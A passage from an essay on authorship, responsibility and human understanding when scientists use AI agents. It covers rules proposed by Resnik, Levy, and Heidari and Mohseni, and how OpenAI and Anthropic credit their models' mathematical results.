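By the same reasoning, scientists who use agents must oversee them, disclose what they did, and answer for the research after publication. This last duty includes answering other scientists' questions, correcting the record, and facing any allegation of misconduct over what the agent did. Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem harsh, since the head of a laboratory doesn't usually take full blame for a student's fraud. They treat agents differently because, in their view, no agent can take the blame as a student can.

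The rule could leave a paper with no eligible author if an agent did the research and a person only read the draft. Resnik and colleagues would require the person to contribute more, ideally from the start of the project. As a fallback, the person could audit the data or repeat part of the experiment.

Mathematicians and AI companies disagree about credit as well as responsibility. In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), Alper, Barany and colleagues reserve both for people because, they argue, AI may hide the human labour behind a result but doesn't replace it. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

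OpenAI treats credit and responsibility separately. Its May 2026 paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a question about distances between points, lists only "OpenAI" as author. Fortnow, in *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), reports that an OpenAI researcher called the result an achievement of the whole company. When OpenAI later released ten more results, it took responsibility for the proofs' correctness but argued that naming people as authors of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how it was produced. *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post on the blog Silicon Reckoner, reproduces the company's statement. Anthropic, as a reader of Fortnow's post noted, instead named Claude as the author of its own solution to the unit distance problem.

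Fortnow compares OpenAI's practice to the paper on the Higgs boson, a particle discovered at CERN. The paper's author line is "ATLAS Collaboration", but nearly 3,000 people are listed at the end, so readers can find out who did the work. The Association for Computing Machinery, a major computer science publisher, doesn't accept collective authorship and requires every author to be an identifiable human being, so OpenAI would have to name people to publish in its journals.

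A company can pay for corrections and may still be there after the people involved have changed jobs, but a reader with a question about a proof needs someone who understands it. In October 2026 a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code released with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, doesn't match the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does prove the result. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models had possibly found two different proofs. Someone who had read both closely would have known whether they were different.

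The companies also influence who explains their results. Tao has said that Anthropic pays mathematicians to formalize and write up its models' solutions, and so chooses who writes the paper, according to Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026). Mathematicians without a company's help may be unable to use the models they want to test. OpenAI and Anthropic have each pledged $5 million to a fund that gives some researchers access, but Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London said that no institution in Romania, her native country, can apply.

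### Can one person answer for more than they can read?

Guidance for authors often assumes that they can examine everything they put their names on. In *AI and authorship* (2026), Branas and Levine require authors to verify the data, code, citations and statistical claims in any AI-assisted work. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (2026), written for astronomers, says that spot checks are not enough and that researchers should understand how a result came about and be able to defend it.

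These rules would severely limit how much agent work one person could publish. A person who spent two hours on each method and worked 20 hours a week would need 15 weeks to read the 150 methods that one team in the August study could try in two days. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Nautilus reports is roughly 250,000 pages long. A person who read 20 pages a day, 250 days a year, would need 50 years to read it.

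Large human collaborations already have a similar problem. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, argues that in much medical research nobody can vouch for the whole paper. The person who analyses the data may hardly understand the hypothesis, and the lead author may be unable to check the analysis. Levy sees three ways to make authorship rules and practice agree. Journals could drop responsibility as a condition of authorship, which might let some AI systems qualify. They could enforce it strictly, which would disqualify many current authors and leave some papers with none. Or they could ask each author to answer only for their own part, which would change current practice least and still exclude AI.

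Authors can divide responsibility only if there are enough of them. A researcher who runs a hundred agents alone has to answer for everything the agents do. A laboratory could share that responsibility with "AI-validation specialists", which The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* mentions as a possible new job. Those specialists would also have to learn their skills somewhere.

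A person could instead answer for the process that produced the results. Financial auditors, for example, sign off on a company's accounts after checking a sample of its transactions. If a random sample shows that about one accepted result in 100 is wrong, a researcher can publish that rate without reading every result. But 1,000 results would include about ten wrong ones, which the researcher would have to correct as they came to light. Spending even two hours a year answering questions about each result would take 2,000 hours, which is a full-time job.

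One person can therefore answer for more work than they can read, if they know the error rate and readers know what the signature covers. This arrangement suits a large batch of similar, low-stakes results, but it suits a safety assessment for a new AI system much less well, because an average error rate doesn't show whether that assessment is wrong.

The legal position is also unclear. US rules allow a finding of misconduct for reckless conduct, and Resnik and colleagues consider it reckless to conduct research with AI without reviewing the output. They add that the authorities need to explain how reckless use differs from merely negligent use. A researcher who read 100 of 10,000 results would have reviewed some of the output, but might not know whether that was enough.

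### Is human skill worth the cost?

Heidari and Mohseni argue that people should keep the ability to judge research even if AI becomes more accurate, less biased and more efficient at it. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. People would be right to use its vaccines, but nobody could say why the vaccines worked or carry on if the oracle disappeared. In their view, one essential aim of science is lasting human understanding that serves human ends. They derive a two-part test for giving a research task to AI:

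1. **Human understanding:** the scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and must keep the skills to do so in future.
2. **Human direction:** accountable people must decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

The first condition applies to the community as a whole, so no individual has to understand everything. An agent may check that a finished analysis reproduces, as long as the researchers understand the analysis. The researchers may not leave the final interpretation to the agent, because they would be reporting a conclusion they couldn't defend. If Lean has checked a proof that nobody can explain, the paper should label the result as verified but not understood. Heidari and Mohseni would have funders pay for the missing explanations, starting with results that many others depend on or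 whose failure would be harmful.

They apply the same idea to training. Because a university can't reliably tell whether a student used AI, they suggest testing what the student can do without it, through oral defences, live data analysis and critiques of unfamiliar papers. If departments recorded the results consistently over several years, they would also learn whether the missing junior loop is real.

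Heidari discloses that the wording of the two-part test came from Claude's suggestions and that Claude drafted several passages of the paper from points the authors supplied. The test allows this much help if the two authors can defend the argument without Claude.

The case against spending time on human understanding is that the time could go toward new discoveries. If fully automated research would produce a treatment one year sooner, and the treatment saves 10,000 lives a year, insisting on slower, human-led research means 10,000 more deaths. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors can use a treatment that has passed clinical trials while researchers work out why it works, as happened with general anaesthesia for more than a century. In an emergency, they would let the people affected, or their representatives, suspend the first condition through a democratic process. They concede that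 some cost remains, because money spent on explaining a treatment that already works can't be spent on finding another.

The philosopher Ortmann holds that people need only establish that an AI system is reliable before they depend on it, because scientists already rely on experts and instruments they don't fully understand. Heidari and Mohseni answer that in those cases someone else still has that understanding and the community can question them, and that someone has to confirm that the AI is reliable.

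Ortmann's view is convincing when people only want to use a result and a proof checker or a clinical trial can test it, but it is much weaker for a safety assessment of a new AI system. Heidari and Mohseni accept that human checks would be less necessary if people could verify that AI systems were reliable and shared human aims. They would still value understanding for its own sake and because self-government depends on it, but someone who cares more about faster cures could reasonably disagree.

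The test also doesn't specify how many skilled people a field needs. If 500 members of a field of 10,000 spent all their time practising without AI, the field would give up 5 percent of its working hours. Those 500 could contest the most important findings but couldn't read everything. A student would have little reason to join them if rivals who used agents published more and got the jobs. Heidari and Mohseni therefore want universities to give weight to mentoring when they hire and promote, and funders to accept time spent on training as a legitimate cost of research.
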